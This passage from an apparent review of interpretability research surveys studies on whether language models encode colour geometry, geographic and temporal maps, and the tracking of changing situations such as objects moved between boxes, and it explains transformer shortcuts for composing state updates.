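A word's activations are the coordinates of a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, one per activation. A map of human colour perception has three dimensions, so these points cannot be laid directly over it. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between points instead. It checks, across all pairs of colours, whether the pairs that are close together in one space are also close together in the other.

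Here are some invented distances for three colours.

| Pair | Distance for people | Distance in the network |
|---|---|---|
| red–orange | 20 | 4 |
| orange–blue | 90 | 5 |
| red–blue | 100 | 9 |

Kendall's τ, a common score for this purpose, uses only the order of the distances. Three distances allow three comparisons: red–orange with orange–blue, red–orange with red–blue, and orange–blue with red–blue. The score is the number of comparisons on which the two columns agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total. Here they agree on all three, so τ = (3 − 0)/3 = 1, the highest possible score. A perfect τ doesn't show that the two spaces have the same shape, because the network puts orange almost halfway between red and blue, while people see it as a near neighbour of red. With three colours, the score could also be due to chance, because three distances have only six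 possible orders. Eighteen colours give 153 distances, so chance is a much less likely explanation.

### BERT and the Munsell chips

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, made this comparison for English colour words. They used a survey in which 51 people gave one-word names to each of 330 colour chips from the Munsell chart. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a space with one axis for lightness, one from red to green and one from blue to yellow. Distances in this space correspond to how different two colours look. The team kept the 18 names that people used most and placed each at the average position of the chips given that name.

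They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are trained a little differently from the language models described so far. BERT and RoBERTa learn to fill in blanked-out words, and ELECTRA learns to detect replaced words. To get a vector for "red", the team averaged a network's activations over sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt", using the same sentences for every colour.

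They also tried two kinds of word statistics. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often than chance two words appear near each other, and a colour word's PMI vector lists its PMI with every other word in the vocabulary. FastText gives each word a single fixed vector learned from the words around it. Neither method processes the sentence a word appears in.

| Source of the word vectors | Kendall's τ | Linear mapping score |
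|---|---|---|
| BERT, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.72 |

A τ of 0.24 means that about 62% of the comparisons agree, compared with 50% by chance. The match is weak but real, since it disappeared when the team shuffled the colours. It was also coarse. Violet's nearest neighbours included purple, lavender and pink in both BERT and CIELAB, but the order of colours within such clusters did not match consistently.

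Abdou and colleagues conclude that large networks capture colour space markedly better than simple statistics. The τ column hardly supports this, because fastText does as well as ELECTRA and almost as well as BERT, even though the networks had the advantage of being scored on their best layer. Size does seem to matter, since the smallest BERT model's best layer scored only 0.08.

The linear mapping score comes from a regression that predicts a chip's CIELAB position from word vectors. It is the share of variance explained, minus the share explained after randomly swapping the chips' colour codes. These scores look much better but are harder to interpret. A chip that 30 people called blue and 21 called turquoise was represented by a mixture of the two word vectors in those proportions. Even if every colour word had an arbitrary vector, a linear map could send "blue" to the right blue and "turquoise"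 to the right turquoise, and the mixture would land in between. Much of the score may therefore come from how people named the chips. Swapping the codes destroys this information too, so the control wouldn't reveal the problem. A large contribution from the naming data would also explain why every method in the table scores between 0.70 and 0.78.

With both methods, the match to human colour vision was weaker for cool colours such as blue and green than for warm ones. It was also weaker for words that often occur in fixed phrases like "Red Army" and "Black Death", where the colour word describes no visible colour, and stronger for words that modify many different nouns. Sentences that directly state an object's colour, such as "the banana is yellow", gave no detectable advantage.

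### Turning the world round

A match between distances doesn't show that a network can use them. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 some of the concepts in a set and tested whether they could work out the rest. For directions, each example in the prompt was a small grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by the direction of the 1, such as "northeast" for the top right-hand corner. A prompt might contain examples of north, east and northeast, and then a new grid for which the right answer was "south". For colours, the prompt paired names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light. The examples were the six primary and secondary colours and 57 shades close to one of them. The model then had to name a colour elsewhere in the space.

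GPT-3 got 30% of the unseen directions right, compared with 13% for random guessing among the eight directions. The GPT-2 models scored close to random guessing. GPT-3 also got 23% of the unseen colours right, out of 367 possible names, though the scoring was generous and counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

GPT-3 could have memorised colour codes, which are common on the web. To test this, Patel and Pavlick rotated all the directions together, so that examples labelled "north" had the 1 on the east side, and they rotated the colours in RGB space in the same way. Accuracy hardly changed, at 29% for directions and 21% for colours. When they assigned the names at random, it fell to 8% and 11%. GPT-3 must therefore have been using relations between the words, such as south being opposite north, which hold wherever the prompt places north.

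This goes beyond a match between distances because the relations helped produce answers, but the evidence still comes only from outputs. GPT-3 was also unreliable. On new grids, it correctly named even the directions it had already been given as examples only 43% of the time.

### Rotten meat red

The Munsell study used some of the plainest colour words in English. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023), in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, collected 953,522 colours with names invented by users of a website, such as "rotten meat red", "mustard taxi yellow" and "mysterious skyscape". They scored each name for how concrete and subjective it was, and tried to map activations from BERT, RoBERTa and T5 onto the colours. The match was poor, and it was worse for more subjective names. The three models again had little or no advantage over FastText.

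The mapping worked better within narrow families of names. Among the yellows, it scored 0.81 for names about the sun and 0.74 for names about bananas, but 0.45 for both groups combined with names about taxis. Names in one family tend to share a word, which the rest of the name modifies only slightly. Across families, the mapping would have to place sunsets and taxis on the same scale of yellow.

The networks did much better when they had to fill in the missing word in sentences such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper". After a few examples, they usually ranked the right word near the top of a list of 81 comparatives, even for subjective names. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the networks retain some structure from language that they cannot translate into colour coordinates. Alternatively, a few comparatives such as "darker" and "lighter" may be right so often that ranking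 them first gives a good score for any pair.

### Colour judgements from GPT-4

Researchers could ask later models to rate how similar two colours are. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) gave GPT models pairs of colours as hex codes, a six-character form of RGB in which #FF0000 is pure red. Across 14 colours, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89, and a map drawn from GPT-4's ratings reproduced the colour wheel.

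GPT-4 also named 330 colours in English and Russian. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 used both, though for different numbers of colours than Russian speakers did. In English, it called 46 colours "turquoise", while people called 15 colours that. GPT-4 sorted the same codes into different categories in the two languages, so its categories did not depend on the codes alone.

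Still, comparing the red, green and blue components of two hex codes gives a rough measure of colour similarity without any knowledge of how colours look. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, therefore compared the GPT models with distances computed from RGB and from LAB, a colour space designed around human perception. Their human ratings covered 93 colours and came from 426 people with typical colour vision.

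They also used a stricter test than correlation. An algorithm receives the two sets of distances without colour names and pairs the colours across the sets so that the distances agree as closely as possible. The researchers then count how many of the 93 colours it paired correctly. Random guessing would get one right on average.

| Compared with people's ratings | Rank correlation | Colours matched without labels |
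|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 did only slightly better than LAB on correlation, but far better on matching. Its structure evidently agreed with people's at the level of single colours, while the simple formulas got only broad regions right. But a low matching rate does not prove that perception is missing, since the ratings of 257 people with red–green colour blindness matched those of people with typical vision for only 7.5% of the colours.

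GPT-4's training included images, so its success doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images caused its improvement over earlier models, because its gain over their average was about as large for musical pitch (0.16) as for colour (0.15). In both studies, the evidence again comes only from the models' outputs.

### Maps of places and dates

Places and dates, like colours, have a known geometry. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama-2 the names of places and historical figures and trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and year of death from the model's activations. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reports the probes' R² values as 0.88 to 0.91 for the coordinates and 0.79 to 0.84 for the years. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Gurnee and Tegmark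 called their findings "the basic ingredients of a world model".

Marcus replied that text already contains such correlations. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a method that only tracks which words occur together will place each pair close together. Researchers had recovered rough maps from text this way as early as 2009.

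His collaborator Ernest Davis proposed a useful test of whether the model uses the map. Researchers would ask the model how far a city that the probe puts in the middle of the Atlantic is from a city that the probe places correctly. If the model relies on the map, its answer should be wrong in the same way as the map. Davis would bet heavily that it isn't. A correct answer wouldn't quite settle the matter, because the probe might have misread an accurate map. Davis also complained that the map treats longitude as a straight scale from −180 to 180 degrees, when longitude wraps round. That seems an unfair criticism of the network, because the researchers chose the scale when they trained the probe.

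### How far word statistics go

Barenholtz tested the objection on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of about 40,000 places and 38,000 people. He replaced the activations with static word vectors, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, and averaged the vectors of the words in each name. The averaged vectors predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

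The word vectors contain indirect clues to location. The names of places further east had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of places further west had vectors closer to those of "purdue" and "baylor", two American universities. Together, these clues help a probe to estimate longitude.

That leaves Llama-2 well ahead, and much of its lead comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96, which is higher than Llama-2's score. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones, though this was much better than the 0.06 for GloVe, one of the sets of word vectors. When Barenholtz used static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries instead of words, R² rose to 0.79 for coordinates, but the median error was about 2,450 km,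 compared with 760 km for Llama-2. For year of death, these vectors did about as well as Llama-2. They had an advantage because each vector belonged to an already identified place or person, whereas Llama-2 had to identify the place or person from the name.

Barenholtz also left out one continent at a time when training the probes. On the missing continent, every method did worse than guessing the continent's average position. If a map is flat and has consistent axes, a probe trained to find north in Europe and Asia should also work in Africa. A curved map could fail this test and still be accurate, and there are reasons to expect curved maps.

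Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive these curves from word counts. Standard methods for making static vectors choose them so that the dot product of two vectors (multiply matching coordinates and add the results) approximates

log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))].

P(i, j) is how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) and P(j) are how often each occurs overall. The score is zero if the two words occur near each other as often as chance would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

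Suppose each season's word scores 1 with itself, 0 with the words for the seasons on either side and −1 with the word for the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0) for spring, (0, 1) for summer, (−1, 0) for autumn and (0, −1) for winter have dot products equal to these scores. They are the corners of a square, in calendar order, although the method's only input was counts.

The square appears because the score depends only on how far apart two seasons are and not on which seasons they are. Karkada and colleagues found that this is roughly true of the months in Wikipedia, and proved that the result must then be a circle, with the m-th month at

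cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12),

plus smaller waves that go round two or more times a year. Historical years don't wrap round, so they form an open, rippled curve, and places form a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover the year or the latitude by adding the waves together in the right proportions. The predicted shapes closely match both static word vectors and the activations of large language models.

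The circle of months remained even after the team deleted all counts of one month appearing near another, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons. "December" and "January" end up close together because both often occur near "ski". Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) derives this pattern from counts too, and shows why it persists after researchers remove pairs such as king–queen from the text.

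*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two chords occur together depends mostly on the musical relation between them, and the theory correctly predicts that the chord vectors form interleaved circles of major and minor chords. Four astronomy books were enough to recover a rough map of the celestial sphere. The same pattern appeared more sharply in the activations of five of the seven large language models examined.

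Neither paper tests the theory on colour words. Karkada and colleagues expect it to apply to the colour wheel, and fastText's performance in the Munsell study makes that plausible. There is a strong case that word statistics alone can produce much of the geometry of places and dates found inside language models.

The geometry can still be useful, and maps learned from secondhand descriptions can still be accurate. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) argues that matching structures are so easy to find that a match alone shows very little. To count as a representation, the structure has to help explain why the system succeeds at a task. Williams's main example is place cells in a rat's brain. Their connections mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings, and several theories hold that the rat uses them to plan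 routes. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models also use structure of this kind, relying on circular representations to answer questions like "What month is five months after November?" The colour studies include no test of use comparable to the Othello experiments, in which researchers edited a model's internal representation of the board.

### Colour without sight

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colours without seeing them. In two studies cited by Abdou and colleagues, such people showed a striking grasp of which colours are similar (Saysani and colleagues, 2018) and of the colours of objects (Kim and colleagues, 2020). These findings contradict the doubts of philosophers since Locke and Hume that people born blind could have coherent knowledge of colour.

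Blind people can evidently learn that orange is closer to red than to blue without ever seeing these colours. So a network whose colour words have the right neighbours need not have anything like visual experience, or reconstruct what a red surface does to light. But blind people have other senses and can ask questions, so these studies don't show that text alone is enough to learn how colours relate. Evidence for that has to come from the text-only networks and the word vectors, whose colour spaces are much cruder than GPT-4's.

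### Distances without a next state

Even if the distances between colours in a network matched those people perceive exactly, this would not show that the network simulates anything. A ripening tomato goes from green through orange to red and stays red. A traffic light goes from green through amber, which is close enough to orange, to red and then back to green. The distances between the colours are the same in both cases, but what follows red is different, so the distances cannot supply the transition rule T.

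The circle of months comes closer, because it puts the months in order. But to get from November to April, the network must still move five places forward round the circle. A separate computation in the layers has to make this move, and researchers have to look for it there. The maps of places have the same limitation. They can show that Lyon lies south-east of Paris, but not where a train that left Paris an hour ago is now.

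## Tracking what happens in a described situation

Unlike Lyon's position, a key's location in a story can change from one sentence to the next. To continue the story sensibly, a language model has to combine the sentences so far to work out the current situation. Studies of this ability are directly relevant to the updating condition, and researchers can determine the correct situation after every sentence.

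### Combining facts and combining events

One of the two abilities researchers call "composition" is combining words or facts into a new meaning. For example, "the capital of the state containing Dallas" combines the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A network could answer from a stored link between Dallas and Austin, which often occur together, or it could retrieve Texas first and then its capital. Researchers can test this by replacing the activations for Texas with those for California in the middle of the forward pass. The answer should change to Sacramento if the network retrieves the state first, and stay Austin if it doesn't.

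Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a test of this kind in a 2025 study of the circuits inside one of them, and the answer did change to Sacramento. This is good evidence of two-step recall, because the new answer depended on an intermediate fact that wasn't in the question. But the Dallas question doesn't describe any events, so the network only had to connect two facts that were already true.

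The other ability is combining events into a new situation. If Mia puts the key in the drawer and then empties the drawer into a bag, the key ends up in the bag. If she empties the drawer first, the key ends up in the drawer. The order matters because each event acts on the situation the previous one left.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) sort the evidence about language models into three tiers of understanding, which cover concepts, the state of the world and general principles. The middle tier includes both the link between Michael Jordan and basketball and the tracking of changes. The two should be treated separately when asking whether models simulate the world internally, because only tracking changes requires a rule for how one state leads to the next.

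### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, looked for representations of changing situations inside two models, BART and T5. Each has an encoder, which processes the whole input at once, and a decoder, which then writes the continuation token by token. The encoder's activations for the opening words can therefore reflect events described later in the input, unlike those in a GPT-style model.

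Some of the texts listed the contents of seven beakers and then gave instructions. In a shortened version, the first beaker has 1 unit of green liquid, the second has 2 red and the third has 3 red. If the instructions are to pour the last red beaker into the first and mix, the first should then hold 4 units of brown liquid and the third should be empty. Other texts came from simple games in which a player explores rooms and handles objects. If a chest contains only an old key and the player picks it up, the chest is then empty, although that isn't stated in the text.

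The team gave both models extra training on each kind of text. They then trained linear probes to recover the facts about each beaker or object from the activations at the words that describe it. A prediction counted as correct only if it got every fact about that beaker or object right.

| Basis of the prediction | Beakers | Game objects |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
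| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assume nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The probe on T5 recovered every beaker at once in 14.3% of cases and the complete game situation in 53.8%. Most of this ability came from training on ordinary text. T5 scored almost as well without the extra training (74.1% and 94.3%), while networks given only the extra training did little better than the simple guesses.

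The team also edited the activations. They took two texts with the same starting beakers, one ending with an instruction that emptied beaker 1 and the other with one that emptied beaker 2. They replaced the activations for beaker 2's description in the first text with those from the second. A model that used the edited activations should then continue as if both beakers were empty, and never pour from them, drain them or mix their contents, even though neither text emptied both. T5's continuations fitted this situation 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unedited texts. BART's figure rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%.

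So the decoder does use what the encoder stores about each beaker, but the evidence that the encoder works out the effect of several instructions is much weaker than it first looked. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, re-examined the beaker results and found that 62.7% of the beakers ended as they had begun. Another 24.9% had held some liquid and ended up empty, often because of an instruction such as "Drain the fourth beaker", which empties the beaker whatever it held before. The probe was right 86.8% of the time on these easy cases, but only 3.1% of the time on the remaining 12.4% of beakers.

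The editing experiment does not support the claim either, because a single instruction emptied each beaker involved. A model could get the same result by recording that beaker 2 is now empty, even if it could not work out what a beaker holds after two pourings.

### Moving objects between boxes

Kim and Schuster then designed a task with fewer shortcuts. A text lists the contents of seven boxes, then describes up to twelve operations that put objects in, take them out or move them. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 2 contains", and the answer is correct only if it names every object in the box and no others. They compared the models with a baseline that picks at random from the objects mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

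The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed, as did two versions of Flan-T5, a T5 model further trained on instructions. These models mostly repeated the boxes' starting contents. Only a GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, consistently beat the baseline. After seven changes to a box, it still listed the contents correctly more than a quarter of the time.

To find out why, Kim and Schuster compared three GPT-3 models with three GPT-3.5 models. All the GPT-3.5 models did better, including one that had no training on human feedback. All three had been trained on a large amount of program code. Kim and Schuster suggest that predicting code requires more tracking than predicting prose, because the right continuation of a program often depends on the current values of its variables. But OpenAI had published little about these models, so other differences between them could have contributed.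 A follow-up study, *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024), provides better evidence because it compared base models with versions that had received additional code training. The added code helped, while added mathematics and tuning on human preferences gave no consistent benefit.

Models can also learn to track a described situation without training on code. T5 became nearly perfect at the box task when Kim and Schuster trained it on examples. A T5 that started from random weights and trained on the same examples almost always answered that the box was empty, so pretraining on ordinary text had taught the first model something useful. After training on sequences of at most two operations, T5 still got more than 45% of the longer sequences right, but it did no better than the baseline when the wording also changed.

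In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) suspected that earlier models had failed because of the odd puzzle format, a list of numbered boxes, rather than because they couldn't track objects. They wrote short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving up to four objects between a bag, a basket, a box and a drawer. They compared models with 48 people, who had at most 40 seconds to read each story before the question. The main test for the models compared the probabilities of two continuations, one in which the character picks up the object from the right place and one in which the character picks it up from a wrong place.

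People chose correctly 79.3% of the time, and did worse when the stories involved more objects and moves. In the Pythia family of models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters, barely above guessing, to 89.6% with 12 billion. The version with 410 million parameters already matched people. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, made hardly any mistakes at any level of difficulty. Pythia's training text included some code, so we can't tell from these results whether training on code is necessary. The comparison with people also slightly favors the models, because a model can draw on every earlier word while it answers.

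### The latest sentence or the present state

There is a way to answer such questions without ever representing the situation. Take this text about three boxes:

The key is in box A, the coin is in box B and the ring is in box C. Move the key to box B. Move the coin to box C.

A network could list the contents of box B by finding the last sentence that names each object and checking which box that sentence mentions. This gives box B for the key and box C for the coin and the ring, so the network would correctly answer "the key". It would not need to represent the intermediate state, when the key and the coin were both in box B.

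If the first sentence stays the same but the rest becomes "Move the contents of box A to box B. Move the contents of box B to box C," the instructions don't name any objects.

| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | key | coin | ring |
| After the first move | empty | key, coin | ring |
| After the second move | empty | empty | key, coin, ring |
| Answer from the latest sentence naming each object | key | coin | ring |

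The method now gets every box wrong. Collecting all the moves and ignoring their order would not help either, because the key ends up in box B if the two moves are reversed. Updating a state works for both versions.

The published examples from Drożdż and Heilbron's stories can all be answered from the latest sentence about the object. Some of the two-way choices are even easier. In the simplest published example, the right continuation repeats a container from the story and the wrong one names two containers the story never mentions, so a model could choose correctly just by preferring repeated words. The high scores show that even small models keep track of who put what where, but not that they update anything. Drożdż and Heilbron also point out that testing a model's outputs cannot identify the method it uses.

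Kim and Schuster included operations that move the contents of a box without naming them. text-davinci-003 still beat the baseline on this version, so it was not relying entirely on the latest sentence about each object. But its accuracy fell quickly towards the baseline as the number of operations grew. T5 also did poorly, even after training on the same kind of example. Nearly all of its mistakes involved operations whose meaning depended on a box's current contents.

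A network could answer all these questions correctly by updating its representation of all three boxes after each sentence, or by tracing the key from box A to B to C only after the question. To tell which method it uses, researchers have to look at what the activations contain before and after the question.

### What a model does when the question comes

Most of the work on mechanisms began with situations in which nothing changes. If a key is in the drawer and a coin is in the bag, a model must represent which object is in which place. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models attach an abstract tag, called a binding ID, to each entity and the same tag to its attribute, which here is the object's place. "Key" and "drawer" carry one tag, and "coin" and "bag" carry another. To find the coin, the model retrieves the place with the matching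 tag. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of the activations for two attributes, the model still paired each with the right entity, as expected if it relies on the tags.

A later paper, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), examined nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten tasks and found that they use more than position to look up a pair. Position worked well for pairs near the beginning and end of the text but became unreliable in the middle, where the models relied more on two other mechanisms. One uses the word the answer is paired with, and the other points directly at the answer.

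*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to objects that move. It used Kim and Schuster's box task and concentrated on CodeLlama-13B, a model trained extensively on code. If the model updates the whole situation as it reads, a probe should recover which box each object is in, whatever the question. A probe should find only the contents of the box named in the question if the model instead waits for the question before working out the answer.

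The results favoured the view that the model waits for the question before working out what each box contains. At the final word of "Box 1 contains the", linear probes located fewer than 30% of the mentioned objects correctly, compared with about 12% by chance. Probes for whether an object was in box 1 reached nearly 90%, where chance is 50%. The probes did no better at the full stop after the last operation, before the question had begun, which suggests that the model hadn't simply discarded the other boxes once the question made them irrelevant.

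The model apparently collected the relevant objects from all over the text in parallel. If, once asked, it had instead worked through the changes to that box in order, one layer after another, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues found no such sequence. Linear probes can miss information in an unusual format, so a hidden running record remains possible, but one isn't needed to explain the answers.

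When the text contains "Remove the jar from box 2", the model marks the word "jar", which makes "jar" less likely in the answer for every box, not just box 2. This never causes a mistake in the original task, because no object is in two boxes at once. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on texts where it matters which box an object is removed from, and wrote three tests of this. The table gives the share of cases in which the model wrongly left an object out of its answer.

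| Test | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it, then ask about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from one box, then ask about another box that also contains a pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove a peach, put it in a different box, then ask about that box | 62% | 1% |

One objection to the hat test is that a sensible reader might assume the instruction was a mistake and remove the hat from the box it is actually in. This objection doesn't apply to the pill test. When the researchers erased the mark from the word "pill" in the cases where CodeLlama-13B had failed, the missing pill reappeared in the model's answer in 73% of them. This is direct evidence that the mark had caused the failure. The same change worked only 24% of the time for the peach, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two operations right.

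This does not look like a transition rule for boxes, under which removing an object should change the contents of only one box. The larger model made fewer of these mistakes, and hardly any with the peach, so an even larger one might make none. All the models in the study date from 2023 or 2024.

The absence of a running record also contrasts with the Dallas question, where the model represented an intermediate fact that researchers could replace. Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), cited by Tang and colleagues, found that language models do not compute the intermediate answers when they solve multi-step mathematics questions. Whether a model computes an intermediate step may therefore depend on the kind of problem.

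### A robot on a grid

One advantage of testing with programs rather than stories is that running a program gives the exact state after every instruction. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The robot can step forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training example showed five 8-by-8 grids before and after running a program, followed by the program, but didn't show the grids in between.

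Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter model on 500,000 such programs. (A press article, MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, puts the number of puzzles at over a million.) The model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of 10,000 new puzzles. As it wrote, they used probes to try to read the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. The strongest probe, a two-layer network, reached 82.3% accuracy.

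But the activations might contain only the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe might be computing where they lead. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the model's activations and changed the meanings of the instructions. One version swapped "turn left" and "turn right". Another gave all five instructions new meanings, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. They ran the programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict where the robot would now be. A probe that computes the robot's position from a list of instructions should learn the new meanings as well as the original ones.

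| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse with the altered meanings, so the activations do contain something about the robot's real movements, but how much is harder to say. Swapping left and right is the fairest comparison because it turns a route into its mirror image, at least where no obstacles interfere. It lowered scores by 1.7 to 5.9 points. Changing all five instructions lowered them more, but four of the new meanings turn the robot, compared with two of the originals, so its direction may be harder to work out. The two-layer probe still scored 76.1% with meanings the model had never encountered, which makes the score of 82.3% much less impressive.

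Jin and Rinard also trained probes to predict the robot's state two instructions ahead, before the model had written those instructions. The results are weak evidence of planning. The two-layer probe scored 77.3%, slightly more than the 75.6% for assuming that the robot's state won't change. One instruction ahead, the probe scored 79.2%, less than the 83.9% for the same assumption, although the assumption starts from the exact present state and the probe has to estimate it.

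MIT News presented the research as the discovery of "simulations of reality developing deep within LLMs". In the same article, Rinard says only that the results are consistent with the model using its internal picture to solve the puzzles, and that the experiments were not designed to show whether it does. An edit like those in the Othello studies could test this. A researcher could change the robot's encoded direction from north to east halfway through a program. If the model uses that picture, it should write the remaining instructions for a robot facing east.

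### Is "the contents of box B" a physical variable?

A key's location is a physical fact, though a very coarse one. The robot's position and direction are closer to the variables of mechanics, but the robot stops after every step, so it has no velocity to track. The beakers are better still, because pouring conserves the amount of liquid. Two units poured into a beaker that holds one make three. But the probe failed on exactly these cases, where a beaker had gained or lost some liquid without ending up empty.

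A variable can also have a physical name but only record what the text says. One test is whether it responds to anything physical. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the keys and scarves in their stories with volcanoes, cathedrals, happiness and made-up words. The models assigned far lower probabilities to the new stories, but their accuracy at saying where each thing was stayed within three percentage points. This suggests that they had not merely learned that keys belong in drawers, but it also means that their tracking did not depend on whether an object could fit. People can follow a tale in which a wizard puts a volcano in a drawer, so the models may well encode information about sizes without using it here. In that case, though, they are tracking where the story has put each thing.

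Taking a pill out of box 0 should not affect a separate pill in box 3, but in CodeLlama-13B the second pill often disappeared too. This also suggests that the mark belongs to the word "pill" rather than to a particular pill in a particular box.

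## How the updates are computed: step by step, by shortcut or by heuristics

CodeLlama-13B's mark on the word "pill" usually leads to the right answer, although the model never updates the contents of a box. Similarly, a probe that reads the correct Othello position after every move shows that the network has worked out the position, but not how. The network might update the position one move at a time, combine the moves by a quicker but still exact method, or add up many rough rules. Researchers have found signs of exact shortcuts and of rough rules, but they have not found a language model that works through a long series of states step by step within a forward pass. The design of these models largely explains why.

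### Why the layers run out

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information to a token from earlier tokens, and a small network, which then processes the result separately at each token. A layer can use only what the layers below it have computed.

A transformer that updates a state step by step needs one layer per step, so the Othello network would run out of layers after a handful of moves. A recurrent neural network, an older design, avoids this limit by feeding its activations at one token into the same computation at the next, so it can make one update per token.

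Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, point out that a transformer with as many layers as there are inputs could do the same, with one update per layer. But texts run to thousands of tokens, far more than a model has layers, so they asked whether a shallow transformer could get the same results another way.

### Eight swaps of three cups

Three cups, A, B and C, stand in a row, and someone makes eight swaps.

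| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C |
| 1 | left and middle | B A C |
| 2 | middle and right | B C A |
| 3 | left and middle | C B A |
| 4 | middle and right | C A B |
| 5 | left and right | B A C |
| 6 | left and middle | A B C |
| 7 | left and right | C B A |
| 8 | middle and right | C A B |

Working down the table takes eight updates, and each one needs the result of the one before. Another method is to combine the swaps in pairs, which doesn't require knowing where any cup is. Swaps 1 and 2 together move the left cup to the right end and the other two cups one place left, a change we can call "rotate left". Swaps 3 and 4 also rotate left, as do swaps 5 and 6, while swaps 7 and 8 rotate right.

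1. The first round turns eight swaps into four instructions: left, left, left, right.
2. In the second round, two rotations to the left make one to the right, and a left and a right cancel out.
3. In the third round, "rotate right" and "do nothing" make "rotate right", which turns ABC into CAB.

The four combinations in the first round don't depend on one another, so a single layer can do them all at once. Doubling the number of swaps adds only one round, so sixteen swaps take four rounds and a hundred take seven.

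Three cups allow an even shorter method. Number the places 0, 1 and 2 from the left, and treat place numbers that differ by 3 as the same place. If a swap exchanges two places whose numbers add up to k, it moves a cup from place x to place k − x. A second swap with sum m then moves the cup to m − (k − x), or x + m − k. After all eight swaps, the cup is at

x + 3 − 2 + 1 − 2 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = x + 4.

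Moving four places is the same as moving one place to the right, with the rightmost cup wrapping around to the left end. That again gives CAB. This method needs only one sum over the list, regardless of its length, and attention heads are good at sums over many tokens.

Liu and her co-authors proved that such shortcuts exist for any system with a finite number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the present one and an input. A transformer can always reproduce such a system by combining updates in pairs, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a large class of systems called solvable, which includes the three cups, the number of layers needn't grow at all. Shuffles of five cups are not solvable. A network of manageable width with a fixed number of layers cannot handle them at every length, unless a widely believed conjecture in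 complexity theory is false.

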